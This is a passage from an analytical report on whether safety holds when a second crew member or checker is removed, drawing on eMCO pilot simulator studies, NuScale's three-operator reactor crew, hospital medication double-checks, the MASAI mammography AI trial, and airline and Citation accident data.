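Crews with a newly woken first officer took the urgent steps about as fast as the other crews. They took longer to clear the warning, mainly because one crew needed 11 minutes, but Rutten and colleagues did not regard this step as time-critical. In one of the three interrupted crews, the first officer felt unfit to act. The captain did both pilots' jobs, including checking his own actions, and later said this took more effort.

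This is weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless. With only five crews, even the most lopsided result would not have been conclusive, because if three crews had been bound to fail anyway, chance would have put all three in the interrupted group one time in ten. The two interrupted first officers whose sleep the researchers could record had slept for only 38 minutes on average and woke from light sleep, which causes less inertia than deep sleep. The experiment measured speed, which sleep inertia usually affects less than accuracy. By the time of the fire, every crew had two people awake in the cockpit, so the comparison doesn't show how a lone pilot would handle a fire.

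The pilot who stayed awake may be a greater concern than the one who rested. Four of the five captains reached at least 7 on the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale while flying alone, and both captains who flew the full period rated their boredom at 6 out of 7. Several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. One said that if the airport had not closed, he would probably have ended the rest period soon anyway because he expected to become critically tired.

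Some of this came from the set-up. The captains had slept badly and could not have coffee or food. The researchers also had no crews flying the same route with both pilots on duty, so they couldn't separate the effects of being alone from those of a short night and a long, dull flight. But some captains said that, to avoid waking the first officer, they moved around less and called the cabin crew or air traffic control less often than they would have liked, which limited their usual ways of staying alert.

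The sleeping pilots did not clearly benefit either. After the uninterrupted flights, one first officer was noticeably less tired than the captain, while the other was just as tired. The interrupted crews said that resuming work as a crew was difficult and took longer, partly because one pilot had missed so much. One captain slowed his own work after the airport closure to give the first officer time to wake up, and later wondered whether that had been safe.

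### The European experiment on workload and decisions

Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, gave lone pilots harder problems. In September 2024, nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. This time the captain rested while the other pilot, usually a first officer, flew. The captains did not sleep but waited in a briefing room or at a coffee bar, and came back two or three minutes after a call from the cockpit. They could then look at the displays and hear what had happened, but to imitate sleep inertia, they were not allowed to act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call.

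In one scenario, a passenger fell ill off the coast of Portugal while the weather at Lisbon, the obvious place to land, got worse until the airport closed. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed over the North Atlantic. Pilots used the NASA-TLX questionnaire, with scales from 0 to 10, to rate their workload before and after the captain resumed duty. The median rating for mental demand before the captain resumed was 3.0 in the medical scenario and 7.9 in the hydraulic one. Ratings for the same hydraulic failures ranged from 0, given by two pilots, to 10, given by two others.

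Once the captain was back on duty, the median in the hydraulic scenario fell only to 6.8. This small drop may understate how much the captain helped, because the crew had different work to do by then, such as choosing where to land, and some captains had started helping before they were supposed to.

The lone pilots carried out the hydraulic checklists correctly. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot just after the first failure, and noticed only because this set off another alarm. He blamed the mistake on his workload. Several pilots said that the A350 made the failures easy to manage and that the same flight would have been much harder in an older Airbus.

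Decisions caused more trouble. In eight of the 18 flights, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain to return, and the crew later changed four of those choices. Not all four were mistakes. One crew changed from Prestwick to Shannon, which had a longer runway and better weather. But one first officer headed for Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed. He found the error only when explaining his decision to the captain in the handover briefing, and the crew went to Faro instead.

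The detour would have added only a few minutes, but discovering the closure during the approach could have been more serious. According to the researchers, the first officer noticed his own mistake while explaining it to a colleague. Someone who only listens can help in this way if the conversation happens early enough. The theory of independent checks leaves out this benefit.

Other flights show the limits of a second pilot. One returning captain also chose Lisbon at first, having missed a notice about conditions there. In the hydraulic scenario, three crews calculated their landing distance without counting on reverse thrust, which still worked. Their calculations ruled out every available airport except London, about an hour further away, although a red warning called for landing as soon as possible. The researchers could not tell whether the crews had chosen a larger safety margin or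 had forgotten about reverse thrust, in which case having two pilots did not prevent the mistake.

Deciding when to call for help was also difficult. In the medical scenario, four pilots called the captain after the first or second message from the cabin, and five waited until a doctor asked for an immediate landing. Those who called early shared the later decisions and tended to have less work. Pilots said that in real life they might wait even longer, for fear of waking a captain without good reason. They also worried that airlines might plan longer flights around captains' rest periods, so that ending one early could mean abandoning the trip.

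In five of the nine medical flights and six of the nine hydraulic ones, the returning captains began using equipment or taking part in decisions before the 15 minutes were up. This probably helped, because they were wide awake. A captain just woken from deep sleep might step in as early but be much less reliable.

The captains' ratings of their own awareness may also be misleading. In the hydraulic scenario, their median score for situation awareness was 46.9 just after they returned, compared with 32.8 for the pilots who had been flying throughout. The captains' median fell to 38.6 after they resumed their duties. The score goes down as the demands on a person go up, so it probably overstates the awareness of someone who is only watching.

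The A350 experiment shared two weaknesses with the A320 one. Each crew flew a rest period only once or twice, too few times for habit or accumulated fatigue to develop. Neither experiment had a group that faced the same emergency after flying normally with two pilots, so they can show how a lone pilot gets into difficulty, but not how much more often this would happen than in an ordinary crew. The A350 crews also knew beforehand that something would interrupt the captain's rest.

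### Sleep inertia

In the final report, Rutten and colleagues identify sleep inertia, incapacitation and cross-checking as the main unsolved problems with eMCO. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, though it fades over that time and varies between people. European guidance already allows a pilot a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit, followed by 20 minutes of recovery before taking the controls. Longer rests make deep sleep more likely and leave the other pilot alone for longer, during which they might need help.

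Crews in both experiments said a fixed recovery period felt artificial, and most of the A350 captains broke the rule. Letting pilots decide when they are ready isn't a good alternative, because people who have just woken tend to overestimate how well they can perform.

After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask. Rutten and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is possible. The flying pilot may also need the toilet during the 150-minute period, since healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average. An urgent need could leave the other pilot in control of the aircraft while still half asleep.

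### Incapacitation

The final report puts the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation among airline pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million, but gives no unit. The figure is most likely per flying hour, since it would then be close to the American figure of one case in 2.2 million hours given earlier. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite the same American study but give the rate as 0.45 cases per 10 million hours, which appears to be a slip for 0.45 per million.

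At one case per million hours, a lone pilot's collapse would be too common to ignore. If every undetected collapse caused a crash, a detection system would have to detect 999 of every 1,000 collapses to meet the once-in-a-billion-hours standard for safety-critical parts. Sleepiness is far more common than collapse, and pilots in the project's survey mentioned it more often than any other kind of impairment.

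The obvious benchmark for such a system is a second pilot. In a 1971 simulator experiment by Harper and colleagues, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated. First officers took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, averaging 90 seconds, and about a quarter did not take over. A first officer who notices the problem must still be willing to overrule a superior. In other simulator trials, with more straightforward incapacitations, the second pilot successfully took control in all but about 1 in 400 cases.

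The final report recommends a device that performs as well as a colleague, with an average detection time of about 90 seconds, which is not a very demanding standard in subtle cases. An alarm that woke the resting pilot would also spare a junior pilot from having to challenge a captain. But Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that can measure all aspects of incapacitation. Eye trackers may fail in poor light or with sunglasses, pilots are unlikely to accept body sensors, and a system that monitors for strange control inputs has little data in cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for a long time.

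Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would then wait an average of 7.5 minutes to be found, five times as long as in the 1971 experiment. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew. Once the collapse is detected, the aircraft must still fly safely until the other pilot is fit to take over. Simons (2025) argues that a sudden loss of consciousness could be catastrophic because the flying pilot might be unable to wake the sleeping one. Simons would therefore allow eMCO only with reliable monitoring and alarms, and new automation to cover the time before the other pilot takes over.

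### Cross-checking

A lone pilot has nobody to catch a misheard instruction or a wrong switch. Software can check some predictable actions, such as shutting down an engine, to confirm that the pilot has chosen the correct one. But the final report found no technology or procedure that would replace a colleague's checks across the whole job. A pilot who checks their own work may repeat the mistake, as in Swain and Guttmann's example of someone adding the same column of figures twice.

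The A350 pilots suggested a system that would recommend diversion airports based on the weather, the runway and any failures on board. It might have caught the Lisbon error, because it would not depend on the pilot reading a notice. It could also introduce new errors. Skitka's students followed more than half of the wrong instructions, even with accurate gauges in front of them, and a busy pilot over the Atlantic would have less opportunity to check.

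Delaying irreversible actions until the other pilot has recovered would keep the human check. A pilot can do this when choosing between two distant airports, but can't wait 35 minutes to fight an engine fire.

### What "cannot be demonstrated" means

The final report concludes that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The experiments did not show that one pilot in cruise is less safe than two, and could not have, because they included no normal crew for comparison. But the equivalence test requires the people proposing the change to supply the evidence, so failing to demonstrate equivalent safety is enough to stop the change.

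The researchers also had no finished system to test. Manufacturers did not give them details of the equipment that would monitor pilots, support handover briefings or keep the aircraft safe if a pilot collapsed. The simulators represented today's aircraft, with improvised procedures added. Better equipment might solve some of the problems, and the researchers' conclusion does not rule this out.

More simulator flights would help, but they probably could not settle the question alone. If normal crews made a serious error in 5% of difficult scenarios and eMCO crews did so in 10%, researchers would need more than 400 crews in each group to have a good chance of detecting even this doubling. A smaller trial could still be much better than these two if it included normal crews, real sleep at night, repeated rest periods and the manufacturers' actual equipment.

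### The manufacturers' case

EASA's *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment Framework*, a summary of the project, describes the main European manufacturers as confident that they can meet the safety objective. Airbus's 2022 design aims include detecting incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload, helping the pilot manage failures, making the aircraft more resilient in abnormal events and allowing a safe toilet break. These aims address most of the problems the researchers found, but evidence that the designs achieve them is missing.

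Parts of the argument are already credible. Some aircraft can descend automatically if the cabin loses pressure, and some small ones can land themselves if the pilot can't. Pilots already fly alone for short periods while a colleague rests or visits the toilet. Most of the lone A350 pilots managed a serious double failure without reaching their limits when the autopilot was working. Regular rest might also leave both pilots fresher for landing, which would be a safety benefit to weigh against the risks, but the final report left open whether rest would have this effect.

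The savings quoted earlier are uncertain because carrying fewer pilots on long flights could require regulators to extend the hours that two pilots may work. The final report found no sign that European regulators planned to do this, so it did not predict that saving. Without it, airlines would pay for new equipment, procedures and training and still employ about the same number of pilots.

Single-pilot operations are harder because there is no second pilot to wake. With two pilots, the autopilot can give the resting one some time to take over during cruise. During takeoff or landing, a system would have to detect incapacitation almost at once. Rutten and colleagues' report on single-pilot operations concludes that the aircraft would in practice need to be able to fly itself, including choosing an airport and landing there. The pilot would then be useful mainly for making decisions when something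 unforeseen happened, possibly after hours with very little to do.

The project's findings inform an EASA rulemaking task on eMCO. The European rules described in the final report require two pilots for commercial flights in aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Smaller aircraft can fly commercially with one pilot under certain conditions, partly because an accident would kill fewer people. Since the rules accept more risk in smaller aircraft, this exception is not evidence that one pilot in a large airliner would be as safe as two.

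## Trials of second checks in control rooms and hospitals

NuScale Power, an American reactor company, tested a smaller crew in a simulator of the control room it had designed, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the result. The European researchers who studied lone pilots had no finished cockpit to use for such a test.

US rules set the minimum number of licensed operators on site, in the control room and at the controls, but the staffing table covers no more than two reactors per control room. The rules also require a licensed operator at the controls for each fuelled reactor. NuScale designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors run from one room, which would have required up to 12 operators at the controls. The company first proposed a crew of six, and later three. NuScale Power's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021) sets out the case for three and includes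 the NRC's evaluation of it.

### How NuScale tested a crew of three

NuScale tested six-person crews in August 2016 and three-person crews in May 2019. Each time, two crews ran three difficult scenarios. In one of the 2019 scenarios, a module leaked coolant and its core was damaged whatever the crew did. In another, one module had a severe accident while other problems developed on a second. In the third, a single event affected every module, and the crew had to shut them down by hand.

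Observers timed the crews' tasks. The operators rated their workload on the NASA-TLX scale and answered questions about the state of the plant. Both crews finished every timed task within its limit, and the only unfinished task was an administrative one with no deadline. Average workload ranged from 13 to 21 out of 100, depending on the operator's role. The highest single rating was 80, from a supervisor in the scenario where the crew could not succeed. Scores on the plant questions averaged 97%.

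These results are good, but they come from only six runs. Even if the runs were independent, six successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 39%, at 95% confidence. NuScale did not run six-person crews through the 2019 scenarios, so the closest comparison is a warm-up in which the three-person crews ran the 2016 scenarios. Their workload was similar to that of the earlier six-person crews, and their average awareness score was the same, at 93%. But by then the three-person crews had trained for hundreds of hours, and NuScale had improved the displays.

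All three operators were in the room when each scenario began, although the plan allows one of them to be elsewhere on site. The scenarios were meant to reveal overload, and they do not show how well three people stay alert through an ordinary night shift. Such a shift would probably be very quiet, since one of the two reactor operators averaged a workload of only 13 out of 100 even in emergencies that NuScale had designed to be hard.

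### Why the regulator accepted the smaller crew

The plant's design probably did more than the simulator runs to persuade the NRC. In the accidents the plant must be able to withstand, its safety systems work without operator action. In rarer accidents, when several safety systems fail together, only two human actions matter, and one operator can do either from the control room. In the most urgent case NuScale analysed, the crew would have about 90 minutes to add water.

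The NRC therefore allows a plant to use the three-person plan only if it keeps these features, along with displays that lead operators directly to the right procedure. Three is the minimum number of licensed operators, and the plant is assumed to have other staff to handle refuelling, firefighting and calls to outside agencies.

NuScale also removed a post meant mainly to provide a second opinion. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC required plants to have a shift technical advisor, a person with engineering training who could assess an accident independently of the operators. NuScale listed 27 tasks for this advisor. Seventeen were oversight tasks that the control room supervisor also had, eight concerned the emergency plan, and two were administrative. NuScale argued that leaving the 17 oversight tasks to the supervisor alone would not add significant work.

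That is true of workload, but it is a weak argument about safety, because an independent check always duplicates someone else's work. NuScale replaces the advisor with a second senior operator, who can advise the supervisor while also working as one of the two reactor operators. This person has much the same training as the supervisor and has been following the same events from the same room. These conditions tend to make a check less independent. The NRC's staff agreed that better operator training would not by itself justify dropping the advisor. They accepted the change because the design leaves the crew time to consult engineers elsewhere. The NRC's advisory committee also found the three-person crew adequate.

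### Newer rules for reactor crews

Part 53, a new licensing framework for nuclear plants, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society. Its staffing section in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, has no fixed table of crew sizes. The applicant proposes a staffing plan, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves or rejects. If the plant relies on people to limit the effects of an accident, the applicant must support the proposed staffing numbers with human factors analysis, the study of how people work with equipment.

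Other plants can show that they meet the safety criteria without human action. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, these plants can use "generally licensed" operators instead of individually licensed ones. They must still have enough operators to monitor the reactors continuously. Every plant must also give the shift access to engineering expertise from someone with a relevant degree or a professional engineer's licence. The rule therefore still requires the technical advisor's knowledge, but not a separate advisor in the control room.

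Part 53 also lets a machine refuse unsafe demands for electricity, a job that might otherwise need a person. Under *Facility licensee requirements*, another section of the Code, a plant that adjusts its output to follow demand must have an operator, an automated control system or an automatic protection system with extra-cautious limits that can do this. A licensed operator must normally monitor the plant while anyone uses equipment that could indirectly change the reactor's power, but this requirement does not apply while the plant is following demand.

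In May 2026 the NRC proposed another framework, Part 57, for very small reactors and others with similarly low risks. To qualify, a developer would have to show that even a severe hypothetical accident would expose the most affected member of the public to no more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts) of radiation. The Federal Register notice (2026) distinguishes remote monitoring, where someone off site only observes the plant's data, from remote operation, where that person controls the reactor. According to *Proposed Part 57*, the NRC's summary, applicants could include either of these or autonomous operation in their designs. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a fleet of reactors. This would be safest if the reactors could manage without an operator whenever the data link failed.

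### Why hospitals are useful

It is hard to measure how many errors a second person catches in a nuclear control room, because accidents are too rare to provide useful statistics and simulator trials are small. Nurses in a large hospital give thousands of doses of medicine a week, and mistakes are common enough for an observer to record. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs, so researchers can study this check on a large scale.

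Double-checking is popular, but the evidence for it is weak. Watson and Sides cite a 2012 review that found too little evidence either to support the practice or to reject it. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a later systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020). They found 13 studies and rated only three as good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 studies measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

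Most of these studies also did not distinguish independent checks, where the second nurse works out the dose alone, from primed ones. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "this is 5 millilitres, isn't it?" and the second checks whether that seems right. Both nurses sign the same form in either case, so hospital records may not show which kind of check they did.

### Watching nurses check

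*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by having observers watch the checks. The observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients, and recorded whether each check was independent, primed, incomplete or missing. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

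Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of these and an independent check for 1% (36 doses). The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the difference was not statistically significant, and plausible values ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher.

This is strong evidence against a large benefit from primed checks. Under the THERP formulas, even a highly dependent second checker should catch about half of the errors that the first person misses, which is more than the most favourable figure in that range. One possible reason for the difference is that some errors happen after the check. A second nurse who confirms the drug and dose cannot prevent the first from then injecting it too quickly. The comparison is also imperfect because nurses may have skipped checks mainly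 when a dose seemed simple. The 36 independent checks are far too few to show whether independence helps.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses for which the policy did not require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses than for doses that neither required nor received a double-check, a statistically significant difference. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have a reason to ask for a check, in which case requiring one for everything could make the checks less careful. But the nurses who asked may simply have been more careful to begin with. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours of work per 1,000 doses.

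A small randomised experiment was more favourable. Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, planted two mistakes in simulated emergency care. Nurses checking alone detected a wrong dose 9% of the time and a wrong vial 54% of the time, compared with 33% and 100% for pairs. If two nurses had checked independently, at least one would be expected to detect the wrong dose about 17% of the time and the wrong vial about 79% of the time, so the pairs did better than independent checks would. This could be chance, as the trial had only 43 pairs, or talking may have helped the nurses notice something neither would have noticed alone. The nurses also knew they were in a study, so they may have been more careful than a nurse on a ward doing the tenth check of a shift.

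### An AI in place of the second reader

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace most second readings. Researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

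Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found and the reading workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancers detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. The readers missed some of these cancers, while others grew after the screening.

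| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers. About 1.5% of women without cancer were called back in each group, so false alarms were not noticeably more common with AI. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result met the trial's requirement that AI-supported reading be no more than 20% worse, but did not establish that it was better.

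The interval cancers are the more important result, because some cancers found at screening grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the additional cancers would otherwise have been found only after the follow-up ended, if ever. A longer follow-up would help show how many of these women benefited from an earlier diagnosis.

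The trial is good evidence that a device can replace most of a second person's work, but it does not show that one radiologist without AI is as good as two. In the AI group, software read and marked the images, and the riskiest ones went to two radiologists. That selection may have been as important as the software's marks.

Radiologists benefited from the software even though they saw its answer first, while primed checks by nurses did not work. A likely explanation is that the software makes different mistakes from a radiologist. It also draws attention to possible problems, while a nurse who announces the expected dose suggests that there are none. A low score could still make a radiologist careless, which would be automation bias. The interval cancer results suggest that the software's benefits made up for any such effect, at least with this software and these radiologists.

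### What makes a check work in a process plant

Watson and Sides set out how to design checks for plants that handle hazardous materials. Where a check needs to be independent, they recommend separating it from the original work by time and distance and giving the checker different sources of information. They describe two pairs of operators who must confirm that it is safe to move a hazardous material. In the first pair, each operator does the whole check alone, at a different time. In the second, one operator does the check while the other watches. A plant's records might show two signatures in both cases, but the second arrangement gives much less protection, as with the primed checks on the children's wards.

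The timing also depends on what the check is for. Some checks are meant to prevent an error, for example by confirming that a worker has the right valve before turning it, while others reveal an error afterwards. A plant that moves a check later to make it more independent may need to add a delay or a holding tank so that the checker can find a mistake before it takes effect.

Checkers also need to know exactly what to check. Watson and Sides point out that "check the task" could mean checking that someone has done it, done it correctly, or done it at the right time. They recommend short checklists that name the values to check and where to find them. A checker might sign off on "confirm that the tank is safe" without looking at anything, but has to look at the gauge to confirm that "gauge B reads below 2 bar". They also want checkers to know which failure the check is meant to prevent, and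 plants to review whether their checks still catch errors.

A checker who finds a problem must be able to stop the job. A better checklist will not help a junior who is reluctant to challenge a superior. Part 53 requires a design that lets licensed operators start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they are working, which addresses one version of the problem in hardware. A plant could similarly prevent a transfer pump from starting until the checker has entered a separate reading. As with the two-person shutdown discussed earlier, this makes sense only where waiting is safe.

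Watson and Sides found little evidence on how well different types of check work. They based their recommendations on published research and one nuclear operator's experience, not on a trial. Their advice on independence fits the hospital evidence, but Westbrook and colleagues saw too few independent checks to confirm it. A plant could test the advice using deliberate errors, as described earlier.

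### What carries over to vehicles and machinery

A radiologist who is unsure about a mammogram can ask a colleague, since a day's delay rarely matters. The crew of NuScale's reactor also has time to call an engineer. But a truck driver who has not noticed a stopped car may have two seconds to react, and a second person can help only if they are already watching the road and have a way to brake.

The hospital results therefore apply best to work that people do before a vehicle moves or while there is still time to change the plan. Examples are calculating an aircraft's load, checking a train's orders and approving new software for a fleet of trucks. The landing-distance calculations that left out reverse thrust in the A350 experiment were also work of this kind. A second pilot looking over the same calculation might well have accepted it, but someone on the ground who repeated it from the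 original data would have been more likely to notice the omission. The crews had enough time in cruise to use the corrected result.

MASAI's way of sorting cases applies less well to aviation. The software could examine every image before anyone decided how many radiologists should read it. An airline can predict some difficult flights from the weather, but it cannot know at departure which pilot will collapse or which engine will catch fire. A radiologist who falls ill can also stop work without endangering the patient, so the trial could not measure how well a second person protects against incapacitation.

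False alarms also do different kinds of harm in clinics and on roads. Women whom the Swedish clinics called back unnecessarily had more tests and probably an anxious wait. A truck that brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a collision, so a cautious second checker with access to the brakes could make the journey more dangerous.

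## Accident rates after a crew member was removed

Unlike simulators and hospital trials, accident records should show whether real vehicles crashed more often after a crew member was removed. Regulators have checked the records of airliners, business jets and freight trains, but they usually could not tell, because there were too few accidents or too many other changes at the same time.

### Why rates rarely settle the question

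Suppose a railroad runs one-person trains for a million train-miles (a train-mile is one train travelling one mile) without an accident. If its true rate is r accidents per million train-miles and the accidents are unrelated, the probability of seeing none is e^(−r), which falls to 5% when r is about 3. At 95% confidence, the record therefore rules out only a true rate above about three per million.

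US railroads had 1.34 accidents caused by human factors per million train-miles in 2022, according to the Federal Railroad Administration, so three per million would be a bad rate. A railroad with the 2022 rate would have a 26% chance of no such accidents in a million train-miles, and one with twice that rate would still have a 7% chance. A researcher would need about 9 million train-miles of one-person operation for a good chance of detecting a doubling of the 2022 rate, and about 160 million for a good chance of detecting a 20% rise.

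Companies also tend to remove people where the work is easiest. The Indiana Rail Road's lone operators, for example, have set schedules and simple trains. Suppose trains have one accident per million train-miles on simple routes and three on difficult ones. A railroad takes the conductor off the simple routes only, and the accident rate there rises to 1.5 per million. Its one-person trains now have half the accident rate of its two-person trains, even though removing the conductor made them more dangerous.

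Comparing accident rates on the same routes before and after a crew member was removed can hide the effect of the removal, because the equipment that makes a smaller crew possible usually arrives at about the same time. If a new braking system cut accidents by 30% and losing the second person raised them by 20%, the total would fall by 16% (0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84). The railroad could truthfully report that safety had improved since it changed to one-person crews, even though two-person crews with the new brakes would have been safer.

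### The 1981 task force on airline crews

In August 1980 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified a new airliner, the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main pilots' union, wanted a third crew member. President Reagan appointed a task force on the question in March 1981, after an agreement with the union that averted a walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*.

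Airlines had flown jets with two-person crews since the mid-1960s, and by 1980 these jets made 42% of scheduled passenger departures. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, analysed 230 accidents involving scheduled US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. They counted 74 as crew-related, meaning that investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a probable cause or factor.

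| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews had fewer crew-related accidents per departure but more per flight hour. The result reverses because they flew shorter trips. The rates imply an average flight of about 0.9 hours for two-person jets and 1.8 hours for three-person jets. The task force preferred to count departures because most accidents happen near airports. That is reasonable, but the choice of unit determines which crew size appears safer.

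Only the difference in all accidents per departure was statistically significant. Most of it came from Boeing 747s, which had three-person crews and many turbulence injuries. The crew-related rates imply about 23 accidents in two-person jets and 51 in three-person jets. With numbers that small, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could have been about 0.5 to 1.4 times the rate for three-person crews. Per flight hour, it could have been about 1 to 2.7 times the three-person rate.

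Earlier studies had produced different results largely because they covered different accidents and aircraft. The FAA had left out accidents that a crew could not have affected and found a significantly lower accident rate for two-person aircraft than for three-person aircraft. When the task force applied the FAA's criteria, it excluded another 50 accidents and found a slightly higher rate for two-person aircraft, but the difference was not significant. Boeing reported a significantly better record for two-person jets worldwide. ALPA objected that Boeing's three-person group included wide-body jets, which had more accidents. But ALPA's alternative comparison included turboprops in the two-person group, and these had a worse record than two-person jets.

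Near-collisions gave a similar result. Two-person crews reported 15.1 near-collisions per million departures and three-person crews reported 25.2, but the rates per million flight hours were 16.0 and 15.2. The task force also examined separate voluntary reports in which three-person crews had seen the other aircraft in time to avoid it. The third person saw it first in 37% of cases, slightly more than an equal share. This suggests the third person was a useful lookout, although one of the pilots might have seen the aircraft a moment later.

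McLucas and colleagues concluded that the two groups had "statistically indistinguishable" safety records, and therefore that two-person aircraft were "at least as safe". The second conclusion does not follow from the first, because a 40% higher accident rate in two-person aircraft could have gone undetected in the data. Reading the original accident files did not help either, because none of the investigations had considered crew size, even indirectly.

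But the task force also reviewed the DC-9-80's workload tests, cockpit systems and certification flights, rode in cockpits, and held ten days of hearings. It concluded that adding a crew member to the DC-9-80 would not make it safer, and that the remedy for distracted crews was to remove the distractions. It also judged that the coming Boeing 757 and 767 and Airbus A310 might be able to fly safely with two-person crews.

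Airlines later made two pilots the standard crew on large jets, and accident rates fell over the following decades. This makes it unlikely that removing the flight engineer did great harm, but it can't show whether the change had a small effect, because engines, warning systems and training all improved over the same period. The pilots' union ALPA says in *Aviation's Safeguard* that tests proved the two-person crew safe, and it presents the two remaining pilots as the safeguard to keep. The 1981 finding does little to support removing one of them, because a crew without a flight engineer still had a second pilot who could fly the aircraft if the first collapsed.

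### Single-pilot exemptions for Citation jets

A more recent case is the removal of the second pilot from some Cessna Citation business jets. Some Citation models are certified for one pilot, while others, weighing more than 12,500 pounds, require two. From 1984 the FAA granted exemptions that let pilots fly the two-pilot models alone after extra training and checks. It published its decision to end the exemptions on September 28, 2026.

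According to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), a review of 18 years of accidents found that two-pilot models flown by one person had about twice the accident rate of Citations certified for one pilot and flown by one person. Every flight in the comparison had one pilot, so the doubling doesn't measure the value of a second pilot. It could reflect differences between the aircraft, their owners or the pilots' training. To estimate that value, the FAA would need to compare the same models flown by one pilot and by two.

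The rate is also per aircraft rather than per flight hour. If, hypothetically, the exempted jets each flew 300 hours a year and the comparison jets flew 150, the exempted jets would have twice as many accidents per aircraft even if both groups had the same hourly rate. If the exempted jets flew less than the others, the hourly gap would be wider than the gap the FAA reported. The FAA also describes its assumptions about how many pilots were on board as conservative, which suggests that this number was not always clear from the records.

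Faulty training makes the comparison even harder to interpret. The FAA began reviewing the exemptions in 2024, after learning that some providers were training pilots under exemptions that belonged to others. It found incomplete records, required flight training that had been done in a ground-based training device, and improper checks by examiners, some of whom had falsified records. Of the 14 exemption holders operating under Part 61, a set of federal rules for pilot training, 13 lost their exemption or failed to get an extension. Some of the 13 may only have failed to answer the FAA's requests for information, so they did not necessarily all train pilots badly.

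The FAA's notice also mentions two accidents in 2025. In May, a Citation crash killed all six people on board and injured eight on the ground. The pilot, who was flying alone, had received an improper check six months earlier from an examiner employed by an exemption holder. In December, another Citation that required two pilots crashed at Statesville, North Carolina, without a qualified second pilot on board. When the FAA published its notice, investigators had not determined the probable cause of either crash.

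The withdrawal was still reasonable, given how the FAA had run the exemptions. They depended on extra training to make up for the missing pilot, and if pilots often did not get that training, the arrangement was less safe than intended. The training companies also did not stay in contact with the pilots they endorsed, who might not know that an exemption had lapsed. But these problems do not show whether a well-trained pilot flying one of these jets alone is as safe as a crew of two.

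*Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) and Citation Jet Pilots, an owners' and pilots' group, asked the FAA to release its data. On September 29 they asked the agency to delay the change for at least 90 days and set up a joint working group. According to AVweb, they argued that without the accident data nobody outside the agency could check its analysis or separate operators who had followed the conditions from those who hadn't.

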